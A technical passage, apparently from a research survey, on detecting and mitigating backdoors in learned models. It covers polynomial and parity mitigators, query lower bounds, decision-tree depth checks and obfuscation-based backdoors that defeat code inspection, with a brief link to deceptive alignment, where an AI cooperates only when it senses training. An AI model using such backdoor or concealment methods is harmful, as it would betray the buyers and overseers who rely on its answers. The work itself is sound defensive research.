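The bit-by-bit method for parities has an equivalent for affine functions of real numbers. The defender runs the local mitigator at n + 1 points that determine such a function, and then finds the only affine function that passes through the answers. In the unit ball, the points can be the origin and the n points with a single coordinate equal to 1. If the answers are y₀ at the origin and y₁, …, yₙ at the other points, the clean model is

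g(x) = y₀ + x₁(y₁ − y₀) + … + xₙ(yₙ − y₀).

This g is a single fixed function. The defender can delete Eve's model, and every later answer costs n multiplications and no queries.

For n = 1,000, the defender has to clean 1,001 answers. To keep the total failure probability at 8 × 10⁻⁹, s must rise from 20 to 27, because each answer must be about a thousand times less likely to fail. The theorem's bound on the total is then about 17.3 million queries. With the tighter calculation above, 32 surviving trials per point are enough, for a total of about 64,000 queries. Both calculations put the break-even point between 1,300 and 1,400 inputs, close to the figure for parities.

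Unlike a parity, the recovered function is not exact. If each of the n + 1 answers can be off by δ, the error of g at x can reach

(|1 − x₁ − … − xₙ| + |x₁| + … + |xₙ|)·δ.

In the unit ball, this is at most (1 + 2√n)·δ, or about 64δ for n = 1,000. The worst input has every coordinate equal to −1/√n. To keep every answer within δ, a defender must therefore start with a model about 1.3 million times as precise as the answers, instead of 20,000 times.

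This loss depends on the choice of points. If they are the corners of a regular simplex (the n-dimensional equivalent of an equilateral triangle) inscribed in the ball, the bound falls to (1 + √n)·δ. If the region X is itself a simplex and the points are its corners, every input is a weighted average of them, so the error does not grow.

The defender gets a stronger guarantee in return for the lost precision. Once the n + 1 answers are good, g is within tolerance of the target function at every input simultaneously, and resubmitting a filing cannot produce a different answer. But this is not total variation security, so Eve can still influence where g lies within that tolerance.

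The same conversion works for polynomials, but takes more points. A quadratic polynomial in 100 features has 5,151 coefficients, so the defender must clean at least 5,151 answers. Interpolating between them can again magnify their errors.

### The unbiased mitigator at ordinary sizes

The tolerance of δ/n^(1/10) in Theorem 7.7 requires about 3 × 10⁵¹ features, and even then the failure bound is about 11%.

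At n = 1,000, the theorem's general formula gives a tolerance of 1.4δ, which is 1,400 times the model's own tolerance, compared with 20,000 times for the basic mitigator. This smaller tolerance is not a useful guarantee, because with s = 218 the bound on the failure probability is 3.9, and a probability can never exceed 1.

The defender can get a meaningful bound by fixing a wider tolerance and increasing s. The proved failure bound shrinks fastest once the permitted error is at least 1.7δ, where it is 4·exp(−√s/400). It drops below one in a million at about 37 million clean samples. By the proved bounds, the mitigator therefore uses fewer clean samples than learning a linear function from scratch only when there are tens of millions of features, even for one input. Its answers are unbiased at any size, but a defender with 1,000 features and enough clean samples to run it reliably would do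 better to retrain.

### The price of precision for polynomials

For polynomials, the main cost is the precision that the suspect model must already have. By the corrected formula given earlier, a polynomial of degree 2 in 100 features requires

δ₁/δ₀ = 4·(80 × 100 × 2²)² = 4 × 32,000² ≈ 4.1 billion.

The model must be about 4 billion times as accurate as the answer the defender wants, and the labels must follow the polynomial equally closely. If the values are around 1 and the defender wants an answer accurate to within 0.01, the model's error must stay below about 2.4 × 10⁻¹² on at least 39 inputs out of 40. Numbers in the common 32-bit format have a relative rounding error of up to 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a model that outputs them cannot meet this requirement, however well it is trained.

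Under the bound e^(−s/200), a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ requires s = 4,145 trials, or 12,435 queries per answer at three queries per trial. Learning the polynomial from scratch takes at least 5,151 clean samples, one for each coefficient, so a defender who can get labels at a reasonable price may prefer to retrain even when the number of queries is manageable.

As with linear functions, the proof covers unusually bad cases, and most trials lose much less precision. Suppose the three distances from x* fall at the quartiles of their distribution, which are 0.986, 0.993 and 0.997 of the way to the boundary. The weights on the model's answers are then about 13,000, −36,000 and 22,000, so errors can grow by a factor of about 71,000. Such a trial requires far less precision from the model than the theorem does, but still more than an ordinary learned model is likely to have.

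Goldwasser and colleagues show that part of the loss is unavoidable for any method that only queries the model, by comparing two polynomials. For degree 2, one is zero everywhere and the other is 1 − (x₁² + … + xₙ²), which equals 1 at the centre of the unit ball. With 100 features, almost all inputs lie near the ball's boundary, and the second polynomial is below 0.072 on 39 inputs out of 40. Eve can therefore return zero everywhere and be accurate to within 0.072 on those inputs, whichever polynomial is the true one. The defender cannot tell from her answers whether the value at the centre should be 0 or 1, so the error there can be at least ½. With 100 features, then, no such method can guarantee that errors grow by less than about sevenfold. The guaranteed factor is more than 500 million times larger than that. They do not determine where the best possible factor lies between the two.

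## What must be true of the target function

Both kinds of mitigation work only for target functions with a particular structure. The theorems also restrict the input distribution, the label noise and the accuracy of the suspect model. Some of these restrictions look like artefacts of the proofs, but others are unavoidable, because when labels have no structure, the defender can learn almost nothing trustworthy by querying even a very accurate model.

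### The assumptions compared

In each row of the table, the suspect model must satisfy the accuracy requirement. The target function must satisfy it too, because the labels need to follow that function closely.

| Mitigator | Target function | Inputs | Accuracy of the target function and the suspect model | Extra condition on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global, numerical labels (Theorem 6.3) | τ-heavy | uniformly random strings of n bits | squared loss at most (τ/6)² | none |
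| Global, classifiers (Corollary 6.5) | τ-heavy, with values ±1 | uniformly random strings of n bits | error rate at most (τ/12)² | none |
| Local, linear, basic (Theorem 7.1) | affine | uniform over a known convex region | within δ/(20n) of the label on at least 99% of inputs | none |
| Local, linear, unbiased (Theorem 7.7) | affine | uniform over a known convex region | within δ/n of the label on at least 90% of inputs | independent of the input, symmetric about zero, rarely large |
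| Local, polynomial (Theorem 7.12) | polynomial of degree at most d | uniform over a known convex region | within δ₁/(4(80nd²)^d) of the label on all but 1/(20d) of inputs | none |

The polynomial theorem with d = 1 also covers affine functions. It requires 16 times more precision than Theorem 7.1 but allows the model to be inaccurate on 5% of inputs instead of 1%.

Even where the last column is "None", the labels can't be very noisy. If auditors give the wrong verdict on 1% of filings at random, every classifier has an error rate of at least 1%. Corollary 6.5 allows at most 1/144, or 0.7%, even in the easiest case, where the target function is a single parity and τ = 1. The tax office's model is wrong on 10% of filings, so it fails the condition for every τ. It also fails the looser condition derived earlier, which allows an error rate of at most τ/12 and therefore never more than 8.3%.

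This restriction seems stricter than necessary when the noise is random. Suppose that auditors mislabel 5% of filings, regardless of what the filings say, and that the suspect model disagrees with the target function on a fraction q of filings. The model's measured error rate is then 0.05 + 0.9q, so a measured 10% means that q is about 5.6%. Each of the model's Fourier coefficients is within 2q, or about 0.11, of the target function's. The proof allows a difference of up to τ/3, which is 0.17 for the majority of three bits, so the list of large coefficients would still be correct. Goldwasser and colleagues do not make this argument, which requires the defender to know the noise rate and be sure that the noise does not depend on the filing.

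The condition that inputs be uniformly distributed is probably the least realistic. Real populations are far from uniform, and almost every random string of bits is gibberish as a tax filing. A mitigator would collect the model's answers to such strings, and the model's accuracy on real filings is no evidence of how it answers them. A mild departure from uniformity does little harm to the basic local mitigators. If the true density is at least half the uniform density everywhere, any set of inputs is at most twice as likely under the uniform distribution as in the population, so the defender can compensate by halving the permitted fraction of misses.

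### Which assumptions the defender can test

The structure has to belong to the target function because the mitigator uses the suspect model only as a mostly reliable source of that function's values. If the defence relied instead on an assumption about the backdoor, such as that its trigger is small, Eve could violate it, and nobody would notice if her backdoor were undetectable. An assumption about the population distribution is safer because nobody designed that distribution to defeat the defence, unless Eve also influences the data, for example by running the audits that produce the clean samples.

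Besides the model's accuracy, the defender can sometimes test the structure of the labels. For example, Kong and Valiant's method estimates how well the best linear function fits the labels without finding that function.

Samples are much less useful for checking that the inputs are uniform. Suppose the inputs are drawn uniformly from a random half of the 2ⁿ possible strings. A batch of them looks exactly like a batch of uniformly random strings until some string appears twice, which takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples, or about 10¹⁵ for 100-bit strings. Eve may know which strings occur, and she can give any answers on the missing half without losing accuracy. About half of the global mitigator's queries would be strings from that missing half. The defender would therefore have no guarantee, even if the model passed every accuracy check and the inputs passed every feasible uniformity check.

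### Why queries do not help for arbitrary distributions

Goldwasser and colleagues use an older theorem about learning to show that no mitigator can both work for every population distribution and save the defender computing time.

Suppose Eve is honest and delivers the true labelling function. The mitigator is then a learner that can get the true label of any input by querying her model. If such queries do not make learning faster, mitigation cannot be faster than retraining. In *On The Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning*, Feldman (2009) proved that they do not for learners that must work with every distribution, as Kearns, Schapire and Sellie had conjectured in 1994.

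The theorem concerns agnostic learning, which assumes nothing about the labels. The learner has to output a function whose error rate is at most ε above that of the best function in some fixed class. Given any learner A that does this with samples and queries, the following procedure does it with samples alone:

1. Draw a batch of clean samples large enough that, with high probability, every function that A might output or compete against has an error rate on the batch within ε/4 of its error rate in the population.
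2. Treat the batch as if it were the whole population, with every entry equally likely.
3. Run A on this small population, with a permitted excess error of ε/2. When A asks for a random sample, pick an entry from the batch. When A queries an input in the batch, return the recorded label. When A queries any other input, return anything, such as +1.
4. Output the function that A outputs.

The made-up answers in the third step don't affect which function best fits the small population, because inputs outside the batch have probability zero in it. A must succeed on every distribution, including this one, so its output is within ε/2 of the best function on the batch. Moving from the population to the batch and back adds at most ε/4 each way, so the total error is at most ε.

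If the labels are noisy, the batch may contain the same input with opposite labels. Feldman removes such entries in pairs. Every function is wrong about exactly one member of each pair, so removing them does not change which function fits best.

The new procedure takes as long as running A with half the permitted error, plus the time to draw the batch. The batch contains on the order of (v·log(v/ε) + log(1/p))/ε² samples. Here p is the permitted probability of failure, and v is the VC dimension of the functions involved, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that they can label in every possible way.

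The theorem compares running times, so it does not rule out a mitigator that takes as long as retraining but uses fewer clean samples. It applies most directly to global mitigation, where the output is a function from a class with a known VC dimension. The simulation also seems to work against a local mitigator if the mitigator's canonical models come from such a class. Security requires a canonical answer at every input, including those outside the batch, so the simulated mitigator would answer new inputs correctly about as often as a trained model.

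The theorem does not apply to Algorithm 1, the global mitigator for Fourier-heavy functions, because the algorithm's guarantee holds only for uniform inputs. A batch of a million samples covers less than one in 10²⁴ of all 100-bit strings. If the defender ran Algorithm 1 on such a batch, almost every query would fall outside the batch and return a meaningless +1.

### Functions with no structure

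A uniform input distribution alone is not enough. In Lemma 5.2, Goldwasser and colleagues consider uniformly random n-bit strings labeled by a random function h, as if by a coin toss for each string. Eve is again honest and delivers h.

The label of one string then reveals nothing about any other. After k clean samples and q queries, the best a global mitigator can do is store the labels it has seen in a lookup table and guess the rest. The table has at most k + q entries. A learner without queries can fill an equally large table from random samples, although some will be repeats. The expected number of distinct strings among T samples is

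2ⁿ·(1 − (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^T),

which is at least T/2 as long as T is at most 2ⁿ. The lemma therefore replaces the mitigator's k + q samples and queries with about 2(k + q) samples. It assumes that k and q are each at most a quarter of 2ⁿ.

With 20 bits, for example, 200,000 clean samples and 200,000 queries give a table of at most 400,000 entries out of 1,048,576. Guessing the rest leaves an error rate of about 31%. Without queries, a learner would need roughly 504,000 clean samples to see 400,000 distinct strings. Queries reduce the total only modestly, but they replace more than half of the clean samples. That would be a large saving for the tax office if each clean sample requires an audit, though the lemma counts queries and clean samples equally.

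It also says nothing about local mitigation, because a local mitigator facing an honest model can simply query x* and return the answer. Both gaps close once we require security as well as accuracy, which the lemma does not. The argument is short, though it does not appear in the paper. Take any string x*, and let h′ be the function that differs from h only at x*. Then:

- Both functions are almost perfectly accurate models for either population, so Eve may deliver either one in both cases.
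- For a fixed population, security requires nearly the same answer at x* whether Eve delivers h or h′.
- For a fixed model, k clean samples distinguish the two populations only if x* is among them, which has a probability of at most k/2ⁿ.

The mitigator's output at x* is therefore nearly the same whether the true label is h(x*) or its opposite, so it is correct about half the time when averaged over the two cases. This means no secure mitigator, global or local, can do noticeably better than guessing on random functions, however many queries it makes, unless it draws a substantial share of all possible strings as clean samples.

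### Parity with noise

Queries make an enormous difference for some problems that involve neither arbitrary distributions nor random functions but that the theorems don't cover either. The standard example is learning a parity function from noisy labels when the inputs are uniformly random bits.

Without noise, about 1,030 clean samples are enough to identify a parity on 1,000 bits, because each label gives a linear equation. If each label is instead wrong with probability 10%, independently of the input, the defender could look for 1,000 correctly labeled samples and solve their equations, but a given batch of 1,000 is free of errors with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. Faster methods exist, but according to Feldman, the best algorithm known in 2009 took time 2^(O(n/log n)) for a parity on n bits. The problem is equivalent to decoding random linear codes, a long-standing open problem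 in coding theory. Cryptographers call it "learning parity with noise" and rely on its difficulty.

The Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds the parity in polynomial time by querying a reasonably accurate model, as does the bit-by-bit method in the comparison above. A few hundred clean samples with noisy labels are then enough to check the result, since the right parity agrees with about 90% of the labels and any other with about 50%.

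The example suits both kinds of mitigation, but its 10% noise exceeds what Corollary 6.5 allows. At 0.5% noise, which the corollary allows, about one in 150 batches of 1,000 samples has no errors, so retraining is easy at that size. With 10,000 bits, the chance of an error-free batch falls to about 2 × 10⁻²², and mitigation regains its advantage over retraining.

The hardness of noisy parity is a conjecture, and Feldman showed that a possibly weaker one, the existence of one-way functions, also suffices. If one-way functions exist, there is a class of functions on uniformly random bits that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn agnostically with queries but not from random samples alone. Hardness of noisy parity implies that one-way functions exist, but nobody knows whether the reverse is true.

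### Two polynomials that differ at the centre

Even when the target function has enough structure for mitigation, that structure can limit how precisely the defender recovers its values. The comparison of two quadratic polynomials in the previous section comes from Remark 7.13, which covers every even degree d. The polynomials are

h₀(x) = 0 and h₁(x) = (1 − x₁² − … − xₙ²)^(d/2),

with inputs uniform over the unit ball. They differ by 1 at the centre but nearly agree almost everywhere else. The quantity in brackets is at least 1/√n only for inputs within √(1 − 1/√n) of the centre, and a random input is that close with probability

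(1 − 1/√n)^(n/2) ≤ e^(−√n/2).

h₁ is below δ₀ = n^(−d/4) on all other inputs, so a model that always returns 0 is accurate to within δ₀ on almost all inputs, whichever polynomial generated the labels. As in the quadratic case, a mitigator that only queries this model can be off by at least ½ at the centre, so errors can grow by a factor of n^(d/4)/2. With 100 features, this factor is 50 for degree 4 and 5,000 for degree 8.

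The same example gives a stronger bound if Eve may miss on a fixed fraction ε of inputs, as Theorem 7.12 permits. On all but a fraction ε, the quantity in brackets is at most 2·ln(1/ε)/n, so errors can grow by a factor of at least

½·(n / (2·ln(1/ε)))^(d/2).

When d and ε are fixed and n is large, the unavoidable growth is therefore at least of order n^(d/2), while the polynomial mitigator guarantees a factor of order n^d.

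The limit applies only if the defender must recover the true value, which is a stronger requirement than returning a canonical answer. A mitigator could return 0 for every x* in the inner ball, within ½ of the centre, and use Algorithm 5, the polynomial mitigator, elsewhere. Eve would have no influence on its answers in the inner ball, and with 100 features, inputs there are far too rare to affect average accuracy, so the mitigator would satisfy the definition of security. But its answers there would be useless to anyone who needed the true value. Algorithm 5 recovers the true value to within its tolerance, so the limit applies to its guarantee.

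This limit applies to both global and local mitigation. A global mitigator that guaranteed a function close to the true polynomial at every input would face the same two polynomials. Goldwasser and colleagues say that clean samples do not remove the limit either, but they only mention a more elaborate argument for that case and do not give it.

### Correcting polynomials when the input distribution is unknown

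Feldman's theorem might suggest that correction always requires a known input distribution. Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2022), in *Low Degree Testing over the Reals*, do without one, but they make a much stronger assumption about the model. (This is the preprint of the 2023 paper mentioned earlier.)

Their goal is to test whether a function f of n real numbers is a polynomial of degree at most d. They build a corrected version g of f and check whether the two agree on samples from the unknown distribution. For a point p in a small ball around the origin, they draw a random vector q from a Gaussian distribution and calculate

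Σ (−1)^(i+1)·C(d+1, i)·f(p + iq), for i from 1 to d + 1,

where C(d+1, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from d + 1. For quadratics, the weights are 3, −3 and 1, as in the earlier example modulo 11. The most common result over random q becomes g(p), or the median if f is only approximately a polynomial. For points outside the ball, they extrapolate from d + 1 points inside it.

The Gaussian determines where the queries fall, regardless of the unknown distribution, so accuracy on the population does not help. In the approximate case, Arora and colleagues therefore need f to be within some α of a polynomial at every point. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that no efficient test can confirm this.

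The tolerance must also grow from α to 2^((2n)^(O(d)))·R^d·α, where R is the radius of a ball that contains most of the population. For a quadratic in 100 features with R = 1, the factor would be about 10¹²⁰⁰⁰ even if the constant hidden in the exponent were 1, compared with 4 billion for Algorithm 5. Arora and colleagues have rounding errors in mind, which a computer can make extremely small by storing more digits, but this does not work for the errors of a learned model.

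The exact test could still help a defender check the structural assumption. If f differs from every polynomial of degree d on more than a fraction ε of the population, the test rejects it with probability at least 2/3, even if Eve chose it maliciously. (The theorem assumes that f is bounded in some ball.) A suspect model that passes many times is therefore very likely to agree with some polynomial on most of the population. If the model is also accurate on clean samples, the labels agree with that polynomial on most of the population too. Failing the test proves little about the labels, because rounding errors or a backdoor can make a model fail even when the labels follow a polynomial exactly.

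Later work has reduced the number of queries such tests need without relaxing these conditions. *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (2024) lowers it from the order of d⁵ + (d²/ε)·log(1/ε) to d⁵ + d²/ε, and the same change speeds up the approximate test.

The structure that mitigation needs remains unclear. Goldwasser and colleagues give no general necessary and sufficient condition, and they call for broader families that are common in real data. In April 2026, Alam and Saalmann still listed the question as open, along with whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way. For a language model, a self-reduction would have to turn one prompt into several others that each look typical on their own and whose answers together determine the answer to the original.

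## Defending one input when the model's code can be read

The mitigators described so far use only the suspect model's outputs, although a buyer such as the tax office usually receives its code and parameters too. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) let the defender read both, but the defender only has to decide whether a backdoor has changed the model's answer to one given input. They chose this narrower task because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had already shown that a defender who inspects a model without a particular input to check may be unable to detect a backdoor.

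### The game

The game concerns a fixed class F of functions that label n-bit strings with 0 or 1, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. It has five steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution D of inputs and a clean function f from F.
2. Chance draws an input x* from D. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
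4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*.
5. The defender reads the full description of the function it received, may draw random inputs from D with that function's own labels, and accepts or rejects.

The defender wins if it accepts the clean pair or rejects the backdoored one, or if the f* it receives breaks the rule in step 3. Christiano and colleagues call F "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ" if some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with one half for guessing.

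In the tax example, Eve first designs the model honestly. A taxpayer chosen at random, not by Eve, then asks her for a favour, and she alters the model for that person's filing.

The defender's chance depends on this restriction and on Eve committing to f before she sees the trigger x*. Suppose D is uniform and each function in F returns 1 on a single string and 0 on all others. Then f almost certainly returns 0 at x*, and the only function in F that changes this answer is the one that returns 1 there. So the defender can reject whenever the model returns 1 on the given input, and will hardly ever be wrong. If Eve could choose f after seeing x*, she would use the function that returns 1 at x* as the clean one and a function that returns 1 at some other random string as the backdoored one. The defender would then see a random function and an unrelated random string whether or not the model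 was backdoored, and could only guess.

### Defence without computing limits

Since there are only two labels, detecting the backdoor amounts to predicting the clean label f(x) at the input x. The defender accepts if its prediction matches the model's answer and rejects otherwise.

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can defend a single input x when ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of F. The defender draws a batch of about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the suspect model, and uses a 1994 method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth to predict the label at x from the batch. The defender repeats this with many fresh batches and takes a majority vote of the predictions.

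The batches have to be small because a fraction ε of the labels may be wrong. A batch of this size contains a wrong label with probability at most 1/5, and the vote corrects for the batches that do. Even when all of a batch's labels are correct, the prediction can fail, but for a random x this happens with probability at most about 5dε. Overall, the defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε. For d = 100 and ε = 1/100,000, this is 98.5%, with batches of 20,000 inputs.

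The attacker's best strategy shows why the limit depends on d. Eve takes d inputs that F can label in every possible way, gives d − 1 of them probability ε each, and gives the last one the remaining probability. She labels the rare inputs at random. If the trigger is one of them, she flips its label and leaves the other labels unchanged. The labels are equally random with or without the flip, so the defender has to guess. This limits any defender's success rate to 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, or 99.95% in the example. Once ε reaches 1/(d − 1), no defender can do better than random guessing.

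The same paper analyses a defender that draws one random function h from F, favouring those close to the suspect model, and accepts if h agrees with the suspect model at x. An integer m controls how strongly the draw favours close functions. Replacing f by f* changes the probability of drawing any particular h by a factor of at most e^(2mε). This resembles the canonical-model idea in that the draw is similar whichever function Eve delivers, but with the paper's choice of m = 1/ε the factor can be as large as e², about 7.4, so the draws can be far from "nearly the same" in the sense of Goldwasser and colleagues.

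### Defence in reasonable time

The 1994 prediction method takes exponential time, but the defender can replace it with a polynomial-time algorithm if one can learn F from random examples, whatever their distribution. F can then be defended efficiently, provided that ε is below some inverse polynomial in n and 1/δ.

This defence takes a lot of computation. In the proof, the defender learns the function more than 900 times to judge one input with a 1% chance of failure. The defence would be pointless for a tax office with plenty of clean samples, because the office could train a model once and use that. It saves only the time auditors would spend labelling samples, because the suspect model supplies all the labels.

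Efficient defence does not imply efficient learnability. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of 2ⁿ functions that all look random and that no efficient algorithm can learn. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so Eve has no valid f* to offer and the defender can accept everything. They concede that the example is contrived and needs a source of random answers that all parties can consult. They know of no natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

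### Reading a decision tree

Decision trees show what access to the code can add. Here the inputs must be uniformly random, and F consists of all trees with at most s leaves. The defender follows the given input down the tree and counts the distinct bits it reads. This count determines what fraction of random inputs would reach the same leaf, and the defender rejects if that fraction is at most δ/s. The defender needs no samples and evaluates the tree once.

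With s = 1,000 and δ = 1%, the cutoff is one input in 100,000, so the defender rejects any input that reaches a leaf at depth 17 or more. A clean tree has at most 1,000 leaves this deep, and together they receive at most 1% of random inputs, so false alarms are rare.

If a backdoor makes f and f* disagree on x*, they also disagree on every input that matches x* on the bits either tree reads when evaluating x*, because those inputs reach the same leaves. If x* has depth a in f and depth b in f*, these inputs make up at least 2^(−a−b) of the total, so 2^(−a−b) is at most ε. The theorem requires ε to be below (δ/s)², here one in 10 billion. Because x* is random, its leaf in f receives more than one input in 100,000 with 99% probability. When it does, its leaf in f* must receive fewer than one in 100,000, so the defender rejects.

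The usual methods for learning such trees need at least on the order of n examples or queries, and nobody knows whether the trees can be learned in polynomial time from random examples alone. However, the fast check tolerates a smaller ε than the slow vote. There are fewer than 2^9,700 trees with 1,000 leaves on 100 bits, so their VC dimension is below 9,700, and by the bound above an unlimited defender could tolerate an ε nearly 700 times as large.

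Christiano and colleagues call this kind of defence mechanistic, because it examines how the model arrives at an answer. An obvious extension to Boolean formulas would be to check each gate and reject the given input if it produces a pattern that random inputs rarely produce. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this. The clean version returns 1 when the last two bits are both 1. The backdoored version gives a different answer on only one input, where every bit except the last is 1. Written in the straightforward way, the backdoored formula contains a term that is almost never 1 on random inputs, which would reveal the backdoor. Read rearranged the formula so that, on random inputs, every gate receives each possible pattern at least one time in eight, so a defender would have to simplify the formula before inspecting it.

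### Why obfuscation defeats the reader

For general circuits, Eve can make such simplification infeasible. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient strategy defends the class of all polynomial-size circuits, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites circuits so that, when two circuits have the same behaviour, nobody can feasibly tell which one a rewritten circuit came from. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to construct it under well-studied assumptions.

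The proof also uses a pseudorandom function, whose values look like coin tosses to anyone without its secret key. Eve can "puncture" the key at x*. The punctured key still computes the function everywhere else, but its holder cannot feasibly guess the value at x*. The argument compares three circuits, all of which Eve obfuscates:

- the clean circuit, which contains the full key;
- an intermediate circuit, which contains the punctured key and stores the correct answer for x*;
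- the backdoored circuit, which contains the punctured key and stores the opposite answer for x*.

The clean and intermediate circuits behave identically, so the obfuscation hides the difference between them. The intermediate and backdoored circuits differ in one stored bit. Anyone who could tell them apart could also tell the function's true value at x* from a random bit, which the puncturing rules out. So even when given x*, an efficient defender can do hardly better than guess whether the circuit is clean or backdoored.

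The only obstacle is computing time. Eve's backdoor changes the model's output on just one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. For 100-bit inputs and circuits that take at most a million bits to describe, the VC dimension is at most a million, and a defender with unlimited computing time would fail with probability below one in 10²².

In the black-box setting, queries did not help a defender when the target function was random. This theorem shows that reading the code does not help an efficient defender when the target only looks random. The theorem does not affect the mitigators for linear functions and polynomials, which work however much Eve obfuscates the model because they never read its code.

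Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center studied the problem as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when it detects signs of training. They acknowledge that the random trigger has no counterpart in deceptive alignment. They also doubt that ordinary training would produce their obfuscated circuit, though it might produce something obfuscated in a looser sense. An attacker like Eve, however, could obfuscate a model on purpose.

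### Two defences for the same tree

Local mitigation, as Goldwasser and colleagues define it, also deals with one input at a time, but under nearly opposite conditions.

| | Defendability game | Local mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Input distribution | the attacker chooses it | nature fixes it |
| Input to defend | random | the attacker chooses it |
| Correct labels | follow a function in F exactly | may be noisy |
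| Suspect model | must belong to F | any function with good average accuracy |
| Access | code and outputs | outputs only |
| Labels available | the suspect model's own | also clean samples |
| Defender's output | accept or reject | a label |
| Standard | the exact clean label | a canonical label |

The distribution row describes the general definitions, but both the tree check and the local theorems require uniform inputs. The access row also overstates the difference, because the voting defence needs only labelled inputs, not the code. The basic local mitigators need clean samples only to check the model's accuracy. The defender in the game cannot check this and must assume that f* is within ε of f.

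One example illustrates the other rows. Suppose filings are 100 uniformly random bits, and a tree of depth 10 gives the correct verdict on each. For a customer's filing x*, Eve extends the branch that x* follows until it has read 40 bits, then puts the wrong verdict at the end. Her tree has at most 40 extra leaves and is wrong on about one filing in a trillion. The office, which allows for 1,100 leaves and a 1% chance of failure, finds x* at depth 40, beyond the cutoff of 17. It rejects after one evaluation, and the correct verdict is the opposite of the one Eve's tree gives.

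Neither paper gives a local mitigator for trees, but the method for correcting parities extends to them. In arithmetic modulo 2, a tree of depth 10 is a polynomial of degree at most 10. In each trial, the office draws 11 random strings, adds every non-empty selection of them to x*, queries the model at the resulting 2,047 points, and sums the answers modulo 2. If all the answers are right, the sum is the correct verdict at x*. Each point is uniformly random on its own, so if the model errs on at most one input in 38 million, as the global theorem for classifiers requires for such trees, a trial fails at most once in about 18,000. The majority of three trials, which take 6,141 queries, fails less than once in 100 million. The method also works if the model errs on one input in 6,144, but it then needs about 680,000 queries.

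Reading the tree takes thousands of times less computation, but it works only if Eve delivers a small tree. If she delivers an obfuscated circuit with the same answers, the office has no leaf whose depth it can measure, while the 6,141 queries still work. The depth check also relies on the trigger being random. Suppose the correct tree has one rare rule that reads 40 bits and catches a particular kind of fraud, and Eve's customer commits exactly that fraud. If Eve deletes the rule, the filing reaches a shallow leaf and the office accepts the wrong verdict. This case is negligible in the game because a random filing almost never falls under the rule.

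Local mitigation also gets this filing wrong. The labels still follow a tree of depth 10 almost everywhere, so the mitigator returns that tree's verdict, which leaves out the rule. Although this canonical answer does not exactly recover the correct verdict, it is the same whether or not Eve deleted the rule, so she has nothing to sell.

The depth check limits the number of leaves in each tree, while the correction modulo 2 limits the depth. If every tree in the game had depth 10 or less, any two trees that disagreed at all would disagree on at least one in 2²⁰ inputs (about a million), so no backdoor could be rarer than that.

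### Flagging an answer and correcting it

When there are only two labels, a defender who flags an answer as suspect can correct it by returning the other label. With more labels, or with generated text, the defender knows only that the answer is suspect.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (earlier titled *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*), study when flagging can replace correcting. Their results concern attacks at inference time on an honestly trained model. The party that answers the inputs also trained the model and wants it to be sound, and the attacker can only send difficult inputs. Gluch and colleagues point out that the results therefore do not cover backdoors.

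A static defender publishes a model and chooses a flagging rule before any input arrives. An active defender can also compute a new answer after seeing the input. Either defender succeeds if it answers most of the attacker's inputs correctly or flags them noticeably more often than natural inputs. This is a weaker requirement than giving a verdict on each input.

For classification, where every input has one right label, static and active defenders are equally powerful if we ignore how much computation they need. An active defender can always behave like a static one, and a static defender can build the active defender's procedure into its flagging rule. A secret coin toss decides whether the rule copies the active defender's flags or flags each input on which the active defender's answer differs from the published model's. If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong.

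This reasoning fails for generative tasks, where two answers to the same input can differ and both be valid. Assuming several strong cryptographic tools exist, Gluch and colleagues construct a task in which an active defender succeeds but no static one can. Every input has a level, and reaching level ℓ takes about ℓ steps of a computation that nobody can shortcut. A valid answer to an input of level ℓ is another input of level at least ℓ + √ℓ. A model whose training took S steps cannot answer inputs far beyond level S. The attacker starts with an easy input and feeds each answer back in until the model fails. For S equal to a trillion, this takes about two million rounds, ignoring constants. Half of all natural inputs are encrypted, so the attacker can encrypt the hard input without making it stand out, and the flagging rule cannot determine its level. An active defender can still answer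 it by continuing the computation from the attacker's input for about √S more steps, or a million here, using encryption that permits calculation on hidden data.

The active defender in this construction never queries the published model when it answers. The result therefore shows that computing after the input arrives can help, but not that a defender can repair a flawed model by querying it, as a backdoor mitigator must. Gluch and colleagues leave open whether any task requires the defender to reuse the trained model.

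## How far the distinction holds for real neural networks

The theorems cover linear functions, polynomials and Fourier-heavy functions, but most of the models that people buy are neural networks that process images or text. The many backdoor defences for such networks divide along similar lines. Some repair the network's weights once and return a whole model, as global mitigation does. Others leave the weights alone and clean each input, or take a vote over altered copies of it, which resembles local mitigation. Tests against particular attacks support these defences, but they lack a proof that covers every backdoor. The theorems, by contrast, hold for every suspect model that is accurate enough.

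### Repairing the weights

Fine-pruning, which dates from 2018, is still a standard repair. As Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, explain, it relies on an observation about filters, the parts of an image network that each respond to one kind of visual pattern. In some backdoored networks, a few filters are nearly inactive on ordinary images and respond only to the attacker's trigger. The defender therefore takes these steps:

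1. run clean images through the network and record how strongly each filter in the last convolutional layer responds on average;
2. remove the least active filters one by one, until accuracy on a separate set of clean images falls below a chosen limit;
3. train the remaining network a little further on the clean images to recover lost accuracy.

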